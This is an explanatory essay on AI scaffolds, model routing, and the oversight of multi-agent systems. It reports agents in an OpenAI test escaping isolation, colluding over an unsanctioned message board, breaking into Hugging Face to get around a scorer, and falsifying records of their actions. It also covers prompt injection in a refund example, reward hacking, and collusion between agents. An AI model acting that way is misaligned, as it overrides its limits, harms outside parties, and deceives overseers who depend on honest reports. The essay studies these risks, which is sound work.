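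The lag also varies by task. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that recent open models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch's cyber index. The two organisations use different tests, so the higher figure doesn't mean the lag has grown.

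The gap between open-weight models and the leading US models can be larger on harder tasks. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models by a wide margin when British and American government institutes tested it on offensive cyber tasks, although it set a new high for open-weight models. K3 failed at the most advanced stages of turning software flaws into working attacks.

A delay of four to seven months hardly matters to most businesses, since connecting a system to their files may take longer than that, but it could matter a great deal to a bank whose attackers have the newest model. The largest open models are also hard to run. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory even at one byte per parameter, so most people who use the largest open models will still rent access instead of running a downloaded copy themselves.

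### Choosing a model for each step

Few users need the best model for every step, so a system can combine several. The part that decides which model handles a request is called a router. Some routers follow fixed rules, such as sending all summaries to a cheap model, while others predict from the request how likely each model is to succeed. If the chances of success are p₁ for the cheap model and p₂ for the expensive one, their costs are c₁ and c₂, and a right answer is worth V, the expensive model is worth using when

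(p₂ − p₁) × V > c₂ − c₁

Suppose a right answer is worth $1, and the models cost 1 cent and 20 cents. The expensive model is worth using only if it raises the chance of success by more than 19 percentage points. It probably won't for sorting emails, but it might for finding the rounding bug in the online shop.

A system that can test answers may not need to predict which model to use. It can use a cascade, trying the cheap model first and calling the expensive one only if the answer fails the test. Suppose the models cost 1 cent and 20 cents per request, and the cheap one succeeds 70% of the time. With a perfect test, the average cost is 1 + 0.3 × 20, or 7 cents instead of 20. If the test accepts a tenth of wrong answers, 3% of all requests end with a wrong answer from the cheap model and never reach the expensive one.

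It is harder to save money by switching models in the middle of a long agent job, because the new model can't reuse the previous one's stored calculations and has to process the whole history first. It is often simpler to have an expensive model direct the work and give cheap models short, separate tasks.

A router is useful only if it does better than choosing between models at random. In Vals AI's test of web applications, a single GPT 6 Sol agent at medium effort scored 77.6% for $1.22 per application, and a single Claude Opus 5.5 agent scored 91.5% for $4.08. Choosing between the two with equal probability for each application would average about 84.6% for $2.65. The team of Sol agents scored nearly the same but cost 42 cents more per application.

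In the test of Colombian law, a perfect router among the 15 models could have beaten the best single model by at most 7.9 points. This is a rough upper limit, and the realistic one is lower because one of the 15 models will sometimes answer a multiple-choice question correctly by luck. Neither test included an actual router. A real one would fall somewhere between these limits or, if badly designed, below the coin toss.

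Routing helps spread access to advanced capability by letting buyers spend less on frontier models and switch suppliers more easily. But the hardest steps still need a strong model, and the company that makes it can raise the price or refuse to sell.

### Why scaffolds might concentrate the market

Gundlach and colleagues, the MIT FutureTech group that did the leaderboard analysis, accept that good scaffolds could help cheap models compete with expensive ones. But they think the opposite is more likely, for three reasons that all go beyond their data.

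They believe scaffolds probably help expensive models more. If a scaffold raised a cheap model's score from 40% to 50% and an expensive model's from 60% to 80%, the gap would grow from 20 points to 30, and so would the reward for a larger training run. The evidence is mixed. In Gao and colleagues' tests, teams of agents helped the newer model less, while in Starace's experiment the strongest Claude model gained about as much from a better scaffold as the weakest did on the harder questions.

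They also expect good scaffolds to become more expensive, as companies use more inference compute to improve them and include more models in them. This is a forecast, but the arithmetic is plausible. Testing 100 candidate scaffolds on 1,000 tasks at $3 a task costs $300,000, which is too much for most university labs but trivial for OpenAI. Many medium-sized companies could also afford it, since it is a tiny fraction of the cost of a billion-dollar training run. Once someone publishes the winning scaffold, others can copy it without repeating the search.

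Gundlach and colleagues speculate that a company gains from developing a model and its scaffold together. Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust Claude Code to suit Claude, whose inner workings only Anthropic can examine. An outside company would have to train its own frontier model to do the same. If this went far enough, each new Claude model might work worse in other companies' scaffolds. They compare this to Apple's ability to favour its own apps in its App Store.

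Claude models scored exceptionally high in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, but the analysis that found this can't show whether developing the model and scaffold together was the reason. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* gives some support to the idea that joint development helps. In some cases, training small models in the scaffold they would be used in gave an advantage of over 20 points. But METR found no significant advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own plain scaffolds, so any benefit from joint development seems to be small on METR's tasks.

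### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, was one of the most successful scaffolds from a company that didn't start out making models. It let programmers choose between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. SpaceX merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, and in June it agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX wanted a strong coding agent to compete with Claude Code and Codex, and that it had been training a model with Cursor for months.

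SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed on 14 August. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would end the contract that supplied its models to Cursor. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the cutoff, the longest notice the contract allowed, and said it would provide no new models in the meantime. It said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It added that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

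Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". But he said that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Customers could have switched to Claude or Cursor's own models, or paid OpenAI directly and connected their own accounts. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that connected accounts wouldn't have worked for autocomplete, background agents or Auto, the setting that picks a model for the user.

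OpenAI extended access when the deadline came instead of cutting it off, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the editor Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, and that the agreement strengthens protections around the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

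The consultancy IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) had argued that the August decision was a competitive move that would strengthen Codex and push companies to combine models and scaffolds more tightly. The new protections fit OpenAI's explanation better, but they don't rule out a commercial motive. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays unconfirmed guesses from TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock-market listing, and that SpaceX hoped to win OpenAI as a data-centre customer.

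The 5% figure suggests that a scaffold with several suppliers can keep working after losing one. The figure probably understates Cursor's dependence on OpenAI, because OpenAI also withheld future models. Astra came out in September, so Cursor's standard service went without it for about three months, nearly as long as the average open-weight lag. Cursor also had its own models and a very rich owner. A small company that had built its product around one supplier's model would have had about eleven weeks to rebuild it.

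The sale supports both cases. A company built a $60 billion business mainly on other companies' models, and then a company that trains its own models bought it.

### Evidence that would separate the two cases

The most useful evidence would be a regular comparison between the model makers' scaffolds and outside ones. A single comparison can mislead, because Claude Code might win simply by being a better scaffold with any model. Testing two models in both companies' scaffolds gets around this. Suppose the scores were as follows:

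| Model | In Claude Code | In Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 80% | 70% |
| GPT | 72% | 78% |

Claude scores 10 points higher in its own maker's scaffold than in the other, and GPT scores 6 points higher in its own maker's, so the average advantage of the maker's scaffold is 8 points. A better model raises both scores in its row and a better scaffold raises both in its column, so neither changes this average. Adding a good independent scaffold as another column would show how many points an outside builder loses.

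Researchers would need to repeat the test with each new generation of models, using the same tasks and spending limits. If developers' own scaffolds kept a steady advantage of a few points, outside companies could still compete, especially cheaper or more specialised ones. If the advantage grew with every release, that would support Gundlach and colleagues' suspicion about joint development. The existing evidence is patchy. METR's trials show no sign of a growing advantage, while the results of *PostTrainBench* mostly favoured the developers' own scaffolds.

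Scores alone wouldn't show whether outside scaffolds can compete with a model maker's own products if the model maker delayed or refused access to its models. An outside scaffold that is just as good still loses customers if it gets each new model three months late. It would therefore help to record when each new model reaches rival products, at what price, and with which features missing.

The open-weight lag also needs to be measured for complete systems. Epoch AI's four-month figure is based on comparing models, but users choose between the best system they can build around an open model and the best one they can buy. The lag between those systems is shorter than four months if good public scaffolds help open models more, and longer if closed models gain more from their makers' scaffolds. In the second case, it could grow even if the gap between the models stayed the same.

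## Where failures arise when components are joined

A programmer may use one company's model inside another company's editor and connect the editor to her own code. Each party can test its own part, but some faults appear only where the parts meet. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) gives organisations a checklist for finding these faults. It covers the parts of a single agent (the model, its instructions, its tools and its memory) and how builders put agents together, including what each agent may access and what the system logs. Any of these points can fail because the agent works badly, an outsider manipulates it or a tool breaks.

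### A refund, step by step

Suppose a customer tells an online shop's AI system that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The system is allowed to refund damaged goods within 30 days of delivery, but after that it has to ask a member of staff.

The orchestrator asks one subagent to find out whether the kettle was damaged and another to issue the refund. If its instructions leave out the 30-day limit, both subagents can do what it asked and the shop still refunds a two-year-old kettle. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured this kind of information loss. In his "map-reduce" scaffold, a model splits a question into smaller ones, workers answer them separately, and a final call combines the answers. Signs of multiple-choice options appeared in 75 of 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in only 8 of 423 inputs to the workers.

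Retrieval then brings in the customer's emails and the manufacturer's web page. Either could contain a prompt injection, which is hostile text such as an instruction for any AI reading it to refund the customer's last ten orders as well. This can work because the model receives both the shop's instructions and the fetched documents as text, and has to determine which instructions to follow.

The damage depends largely on the agent's permissions. If the payment tool allows a refund only for the order under discussion, the hostile line can do little harm. If the shop gave the agent the same access as its finance manager because that was quicker to set up, a single email could cost it a lot of money.

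Tools can fail too. Khoo and colleagues give the example of a badly built tool that doesn't check who is asking before it takes a privileged action. A tool that an attacker has altered may be harder to notice, because the model receives only the tool's output. If the tool reports that the money went to the customer's card, the model will probably treat that as true unless the builder has provided another way to check.

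An error can last when the system saves it to memory. Suppose the system misreads an email and saves a note that this customer gets refunds without checks. The first mistake costs the shop one kettle, but the note affects every later request from that customer. Someone who reads only the later conversations won't see why the system skips the checks.

Finally, the system tells the customer that her money is on its way and closes the case, perhaps without anyone checking the result. A central check helps. In the Google and MIT study, teams with an orchestrator amplified errors much less than teams of independent agents. Judging an answer by its tone is a poor substitute for checking it, since 91.9% of the errors in Gringras's map-reduce runs were confidently wrong answers.

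The checklist doesn't estimate how often any of this happens. Gringras cites tests of realistic agent deployments that found unsafe behaviour in 51% to 73% of risky scenarios. The testers chose those scenarios because something could go wrong in them, so the rate in ordinary work is presumably much lower.

### Why safe parts can make an unsafe system

Suppose one of the shop's subagents can read every customer's address but can't send anything outside the company. Another can send emails but can't open customer records. Each is fairly safe by itself. Once the first can pass messages to the second, they can email the whole customer list to a stranger without either exceeding its permissions.

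The danger here comes from the connection between the subagents, so testing either one alone would not reveal it. The same can happen with whole models: Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that people can misuse combinations of models that are each safe on their own. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) also describes this risk.

A test also covers only the inputs the tester thought of, and joining parts changes the inputs they receive. The worker models in Gringras's study had to answer questions without the options included in the originals, so a model's good score on the full questions was weak evidence of how well it would do as a worker.

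In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) connect this to Herbert Simon's 1962 description of complex systems, whose overall behavior is hard to infer even for someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction. They add that small changes in how the parts connect can have very different overall effects.

Testing the parts is still worthwhile, because a payment tool that never checks identity is unsafe in almost any system. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty tools form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, before we consider the order in which an agent uses them. The easiest remedy is often to remove connections. If the subagent that reads addresses cannot reach the one that sends emails, nobody has to work out what they might do together.

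### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Agents can also harm people or each other's work while each competently pursues its own goal. Hammond and colleagues sort these failures by whether the agents have the same goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to move right for emergency vehicles, the American rule, and another to move left, the Indian rule. Although each model was following a good rule, the pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Hammond and colleagues expect such problems to shrink as agents get better at communicating, except where there is no time to communicate.

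Conflict occurs when agents with partly different goals reach a result that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the others. In the GovSim benchmark, 15 language models managed shared resources such as fish in a lake. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Newer models may do better, but an agent whose job is to maximise one company's catch still gains by taking more than its share, however intelligent it is.

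Collusion is a form of cooperation that people don't want. In 2017, German petrol stations began to widely adopt software that sets prices using data such as competitors' prices and the weather. Adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competing stations, and by 9% across all markets with some competition. Researchers inferred collusion from these higher margins. Nobody needed to program the software to collude, because software that learns from experience can learn that a price war is unprofitable.

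Hammond and colleagues warn that conflict and collusion, unlike miscoordination, could get worse as agents become more capable. Checking each agent separately might not reveal these problems. *Institutional AI* (2026), which studies collusion between language models in markets, cites a classification of collective risks in which collusion can arise even when every agent follows its own local rules.

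### Many systems, one model

Systems that never exchange a message can fail together if they use the same base model. Suppose 1,000 shops each run an AI system that fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, about ten systems fail on a typical day, and more than 30 almost never fail on the same day. If all the failures come from one flaw in a shared model, no system fails on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 fail on the other day.

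Both cases average ten failures a day, so a regulator who looks only at the average would see no difference. But a payment company that can sort out ten shops' mistaken refunds in a day might not cope with a thousand.

Goemans and colleagues use the term "monoculture" for the dominance of one or a few models, which makes those models' subtle flaws ubiquitous. Kolt and colleagues note that an attack method can also spread across agents with similar designs. A bad tendency in one task can even appear in unrelated ones, and they cite research in which systems that wrote insecure code also tended to give malicious advice and act deceptively.

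Buying models from several suppliers helps, but less than a buyer might hope, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. One advantage of a shared model is that its maker can fix it for every customer at once. The maker can't do this for copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

A cascade differs from a shared flaw because one failure causes the next. Kolt and colleagues give the example of power cuts that cause internet outages, which then cause further power cuts. They expect AI systems with few connections to other systems to carry less risk of cascades. For example, an agent that only summarises documents for one office could do little to disrupt a power grid.

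### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws. Some of the agents escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI.

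OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. But the agents shared an internal service that didn't fully separate its users, and about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through it. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the benchmark, and they began looking for a way to trick the program that scored them. They believed it would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task in the intended way, although METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never implemented this check. Hundreds of agents broke into another company's systems. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the scorer worked, at least partly so that they could get around the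 supposed check.

The message board acted as a shared memory that contained a false entry. About ten hours after the board opened, a new agent learned from an earlier one that the supposed check was in the way. The new agent became the main coordinator and, by METR's estimate, sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. METR traced work by 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents back to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

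This was collusion in Hammond and colleagues' broad sense, because the agents' interests matched but OpenAI didn't want them to cooperate. In the earlier experiments, self-organising agents overwrote each other's files. The agents at OpenAI instead developed rules for stopping and vetoing work, and reached milestones that METR thinks no agent could have reached alone.

Some of the failures came from the models themselves. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and took part anyway. They also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, and succeeded in small ways in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident primarily to one internal research prototype the company never intended to release.

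The system around the models also failed. Isolation was weak and some tasks were broken. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the models were running under reduced safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI considered the incident as much a failure of alignment (training a model to act as its developers intend) as of security.

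Fixing either the isolation or the models' behavior might have prevented the attack. With proper isolation, the same models would probably have tried to cheat separately and achieved much less. Models that reported an impossible task and stopped might never have found the gap in the isolation. METR's account doesn't show how likely either outcome was.

The investigation also had limits that affect the finer details. METR relied on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to read much of its roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. Its datasets missed a small fraction of the activity. OpenAI chose the dates investigated and could redact non-public information, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than METR's estimates of what the messages were about.

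### Misuse through a scaffold

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had built a scaffold around Claude Code. The group meant to do harm with it, whereas nobody at OpenAI asked for an attack on Hugging Face. Goemans and colleagues use the espionage campaign to show how attackers can build capable models into hostile systems.

The scaffold worked for the group. The weak point was between Anthropic, which could test its model before release, and a customer who decided afterwards what to build with it. A developer can test many scaffolds in advance, but not every one that a skilled and well-funded group might invent. A scaffold can also divide a harmful project into steps that look ordinary. A model that is given only one step is less likely to recognise the purpose, much as a refund subagent can't apply a 30-day limit it never received.

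### Evidence that scaffolds often change little

Gringras's main experiment is good evidence against concluding from these cases that putting a model in a scaffold generally makes it less safe. He registered his main hypotheses in advance, collected 62,808 runs and analysed the 60,112 that remained after exclusions. The runs covered six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Four tests measured social bias, truthfulness, whether models refuse the right requests, and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user thinks.

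Across all models and tests, 75.9% of answers were safe when the model answered directly, compared with 75.1% in ReAct (the basic agent loop) and 75.0% when a second agent criticised the first one's answer. Both differences fell within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter.

Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers to 68.6%, or one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The missing answer options may explain part of this drop, but the experiment can't separate their effect from changes in how the models reasoned. When Gringras gave the options back to the workers on 200 questions about bias and truthfulness, four of the five models recovered 40% to 91% of what they had lost, and the fifth, Llama 4, recovered nothing.

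A separate experiment with 4,400 answers compared scaffolded and direct answers within each question format. This time every worker saw the whole question. With multiple-choice questions, 772 of 1,100 answers were correct or safe both with and without the scaffold. With open-ended questions, 837 were correct or safe with the scaffold and 843 without it. The format made a much bigger difference. On the sycophancy questions, models resisted the user's opinion 33.7% of the time with multiple choice and 53.3% of the time with open-ended answers. Gringras scored the two formats by different methods, so some of that gap may come from the scoring.

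Some effects were large, in both directions, which the averages don't show. Under map-reduce, Opus 4.6's score for resisting sycophancy fell by 16.8 points, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8 on the same questions. Adding a critic raised truthfulness by 4.1 points but cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions where the passage gave the answer, possibly because the critic made models too ready to say the answer was unknown. A company that chose a critic based on the overall average could get a noticeably worse system for some of its work.

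Gringras also found that the choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in results, while the choice of test explained 15.1%. These shares depend on what the study includes, as with the leaderboard data on capability. He cites a study of 750 tasks for agents in physical settings, in which the agent's design affected safety more than the choice of model did.

Opus 4.6 built much of the experiment and was also one of the models tested, which may have biased the results. Without its results, the loss from map-reduce is 5.6 points instead of 7.3, so the main finding still holds. A more important limit is that the experiment tested only answers to questions. The ReAct agents had a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad, but they couldn't browse the web, spend money or reach another company's computers. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about hostile web pages, excessive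 permissions or attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

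## Whether a system of parts is easier to oversee than one model

Many of these failures arise where one component passes something to another, but a person or a program can also read what is being passed and stop it. A single model has fewer places where this is possible. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that dividing AI into parts could make even extremely capable systems manageable.

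### Services instead of one agent

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed that a large collection of AI systems, each performing a task such as translating a book or designing a bridge, could have the same abilities as a single superintelligent agent. He called this Comprehensive AI Services. He was responding to the fear that AI research would end in one such agent, which would improve itself and pursue its own goal across the world.

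He argues that people want AI for particular tasks, such as producing a translation or a bridge, and that no single task requires every ability at once. People will also want new services, and developing those is itself a task that AI can increasingly take over. The collection of services could therefore come to do almost anything, including AI research, without any one system that rewrites itself.

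The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same things along the way, such as more resources and ways to stay switched on. Drexler accepts this only for goals that have no limit in scope or time. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, and that would still be true if it were far more intelligent. Gathering resources for the future would make it slower and more expensive, so developers who select for speed and cost would tend to remove that behavior.

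People would still make the big decisions. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options, and a government or company rarely has to choose a long-term strategy within seconds. But the AI must not gain by manipulating the people it advises, so Drexler proposes scoring its advice by the result it would have if people followed it.

Suppose a plan would earn a company $10 million. The board has a 30% chance of accepting an honest presentation and a 90% chance of accepting a misleading one. If the developer scores the adviser by what the company actually earns, an honest presentation scores $3 million on average and a misleading one $9 million. If the developer instead scores the adviser by what the plan would earn if accepted, both presentations score $10 million, so the adviser gains nothing by misleading the board. In practice, the developer sees results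 only for accepted plans and has to estimate the rest. Drexler also concedes that competition may favour advisers whose advice is appealing rather than good.

### Separate planners, critics and agents

Drexler later applied these ideas to language models in *The Open Agency Model*. Suppose a company wants to build a factory. Several models write competing plans, and other models compare the plans and look for flaws. People choose one, and separate agents carry out parts of it, each with a budget and a deadline. Further models monitor the results so that people can revise the plan.

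| | Single agent | Open agency |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Inside the agent, which may resist changes to them | People supply them as prompts |
| Plans | Possibly hidden | Written out, with most of them rejected |
| Actions | The planner carries out its own plan | Separate agents do limited tasks |
| Control | People may have one chance to set the goals | People keep redirecting the work |

A planner that aimed to gain power would have to put the steps for doing so in a plan that critics read and other agents carry out. The design fails if the critics collude with the planner. Drexler thinks collusion is fragile when many systems have different knowledge and objectives, when a single dissenter can expose the rest, and when each system makes one decision without memory of earlier ones.

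Sufficiently different systems are hard to find, because even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In his later essay, Drexler also allows one large model to fill every role. This would be convenient but would remove much of the independence his earlier argument relied on.

Having many agents doesn't guarantee safety either. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face numbered in the hundreds, but they were similar, could read each other's messages and didn't need every agent to take part. Drexler had listed these conditions as favourable to collusion.

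### Christiano's case for readable steps

Christiano argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that, for language-model agents at a given level of capability, people are safer the more of that capability comes from scaffolds and the less from larger models.

One reason is that such an agent chooses its steps with a language model, which has learned from human writing and ratings and so will mostly propose steps that a person would approve of. Asked to fix the discount bug, it suggests reading the code and running the tests. Developers don't have to turn the goal into a score, such as whether the tests pass, and train a model on it by trial and error. A model trained that way might learn to alter the tests instead of fixing the bug, which researchers call reward hacking.

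Another reason is that a good scaffold can reach the same capability with a weaker model. Christiano thought the risk of a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims depends on the complexity of what they train as a single unit. People design the connections in a scaffold, so the connections make the system more capable without making the trained unit more complex. They also let people see what the system is doing and intervene in more places.

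Christiano acknowledged that such agents might bring new risks. He also limited his claim to systems whose steps mean something to a reader, which excludes those where each model call is only a small part of a larger computation. For example, each move in MAKER's solution to a million-step puzzle is easy to read, but someone reading one move a second would need about 12 days to read them all and would learn very little about the strategy.

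Christiano thought language-model agents might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared. That forecast now looks wrong, because in July 2026 OpenAI's agents were breaking into other companies' systems, partly to find out how to get around a scorer. These break-ins count less clearly against his argument for relying on readable steps. Developers now train agents extensively with reinforcement learning, and he made the argument because he worried about that kind of optimisation.

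### The pressure to let tools act

Both arguments depend on people continuing to use systems with limited roles. The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that they won't. A "tool AI" only supplies information and leaves every action to a person. Gwern expects agents that act on their own to outcompete tool AIs because agents will be more efficient and valuable, and also more intelligent, since they can learn from acting and learn how to learn.

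Requiring a person to approve every action makes an agent much slower. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions to fix a bug, at five seconds each. It finishes in about 17 minutes. If a programmer spends 30 seconds approving each action, the job takes almost two hours and occupies the programmer for most of that time. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies build agents because their customers want them. It also argues that training models to be more effective tends to make them more like agents, whether or not the engineers intend this.

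A planning tool might recommend expanding its own role. *Tools want to become agents* describes a case where someone requests the best plan that uses only the resources they control. The AI is one of those resources and may be uniquely good at the job, so the best plan may be to give it more to do. The essay presents this as a fairly weak argument. In an open agency, critics would at least see the recommendation before anyone acted on it.

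Gwern was right about where the market was heading, since companies now sell agents that run commands and start subagents without asking. But his argument is stronger against requiring approval for every action than against limiting the task. The agent that fixes the discount bug can work alone for 17 minutes and still stop when the bug is fixed.

But some customers will want systems that pursue goals with no natural end. Drexler himself describes a system with internet access that learns to maximise the money flowing into certain accounts, and might crash a power grid to profit from a bet on falling share prices. He admits there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and expects someone to build unsafe agents unless others prevent them from doing so.

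### What training does to the readable steps

Drexler also expected developers to keep building broad systems out of specialised parts. He found it implausible that training a single system by trial and error would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving. He may still be right about driving, but one general model can now converse, write software and interpret images, and it often fills several roles in the same system.

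A critic who replied to Christiano's essay expected training to move the agent's work inside the model, where people can't read it as a series of simple steps. Zhao and colleagues' small experiment shows how this can happen. Once their model was more accurate without its legal scaffold than it had been with it, a developer would have little reason to keep the scaffold's written comparison with past cases, which gave the overseer a record of the cases the model had considered.

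A model's visible reasoning doesn't fully replace that record. GPT-6 Astra did well on the ARC-AGI-3 games even with its reasoning effort set to "none", so a model can apparently do fairly difficult work without writing much reasoning to monitor. Its moves are still visible, but a move alone may not show why the model made it.

Even when a model writes out its reasoning, the text may not give the real cause of its behaviour. Suppose a hiring system rejects an applicant and cites only a lack of experience. If a researcher changes nothing but the applicant's name and the decision changes, the explanation left out something that mattered. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring of written reasoning as an opportunity to catch misbehaviour early, but cautions that significant problems remain in judging how faithful such methods are.

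Messages between components have an advantage here, because the receiving model may have nothing else to work from. Drexler points out that a plan has to make sense to the agents that carry it out, and that critics can reject one that is poorly explained. Gringras's experiment provides some evidence that messages affect behaviour, since most of the models improved when he restored the missing answer options to the workers' messages. He could find the omission because the messages were ordinary text.

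A message can still be false or incomplete. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified records of their actions in small ways, though METR learned a great deal from the transcripts. An agent has a reason to make a record look good if it believes the record will affect its score.

Training several agents together could also make their messages harder to understand. When Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 to direct subagents, it kept the subagents frozen, so the orchestrator had to write instructions that an existing language model could follow. If a developer trained the orchestrator and subagents together and rewarded only the final result, nothing would require their messages to remain clear to people. This is a prediction based on how the training works, and the Kimi results don't show it.

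Testing Christiano's claim requires comparing a system of parts with a single model of equal ability, and none of this evidence comes from such a comparison. It supports the narrower claim that readable messages help people find faults when the messages contain information the next component needs.

### General ability spread across a network

Tomašev and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, consider the possibility that the ability to do everything people routinely do will first appear in a network of agents that each lack it, rather than in a single system. They call this the "patchwork AGI" (artificial general intelligence) hypothesis.

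The argument is mostly economic. The best model is too expensive for most tasks, so companies will build many cheaper, specialised agents and software to pass work between them. Shared communication standards make it easier for one agent to find and use another. General ability could then accumulate gradually, or arrive suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator to coordinate the agents. The network might not need an orchestrator if agents can hire each other, and agents could also pay people to do the tasks they can't.

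Their example is a financial report. One agent finds the company's filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis, and an orchestrator combines the results. Centralised teams did best at financial analysis in Kim, Gu and colleagues' experiments, but the teams extended an ability that a single agent already partly had. General models that can fill every role also weaken the economic case for a patchwork of specialised agents, unless those agents stay much cheaper.

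If the hypothesis is right, testing each agent separately could miss the most important change. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore monitor the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and how quickly new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They would also map which agents communicate, looking for a stable, closely connected group that might be turning into an "intelligence core". Agents that copy, delete or replace themselves would make the map hard to keep current.

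They propose to run such agents in a controlled market with limited connections to the outside world. Every agent would have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner, and the market would record its transactions in a log that nobody could alter. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or halt trading if activity suddenly surged. Before taking on a high-risk task, an agent would deposit money, which it would lose if an overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently.

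Their main reason for optimism, which resembles Drexler's, is that visible transactions between agents may be easier to regulate than the hidden workings of a single powerful model. This is plausible for payments and data access, which the market can block. It is less convincing for intentions, because two agents can make ordinary-looking trades that serve a harmful plan. The log also covers only the channels its designers know about, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack communicated through a channel that OpenAI hadn't meant them to use.

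A system of well-behaved parts can also go wrong without any secret plan. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* compared such a system to a misaligned corporation made up of good people. The commenter also questioned whether a system with many parts could be given new goals as easily as Drexler suggests, since corporations and totalitarian regimes can be very hard to redirect.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several of these difficulties. The agents may act too often for people to check, and could overwhelm or manipulate the people who try. Careful agents may cost more and lose business to careless ones. Whoever runs the market's central controls could abuse them, and a powerful group of agents might take them over. Many of the proposed safeguards aren't fully developed yet.

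### Where the advantage holds

In the online shop's refund system, the agent that decides on a refund should not be able to send the money itself. The critic should see the original order and delivery date, because a critic that reads only the first agent's summary will probably repeat that agent's mistakes. Ideally, the critic would also use a different model from the first agent. The payment tool should enforce the 30-day limit in ordinary code, so that the limit still holds if both models fail.

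Each request should also end when the case closes, with no notes carried over unless a person or program has checked them. The agents should be able to communicate only through channels that the shop records. If the developer trains the system further, the developer should avoid rewarding agents for reasoning that merely looks good to the monitor, and check afterwards that people can still follow the messages.

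A system of parts can be harder to oversee than a single model. If copies of one model write, approve and carry out a plan, with a shared memory and the same permissions, dividing the work into roles provides little independent checking. The people overseeing the system have more messages to read and more connections to secure, but may catch few additional mistakes.

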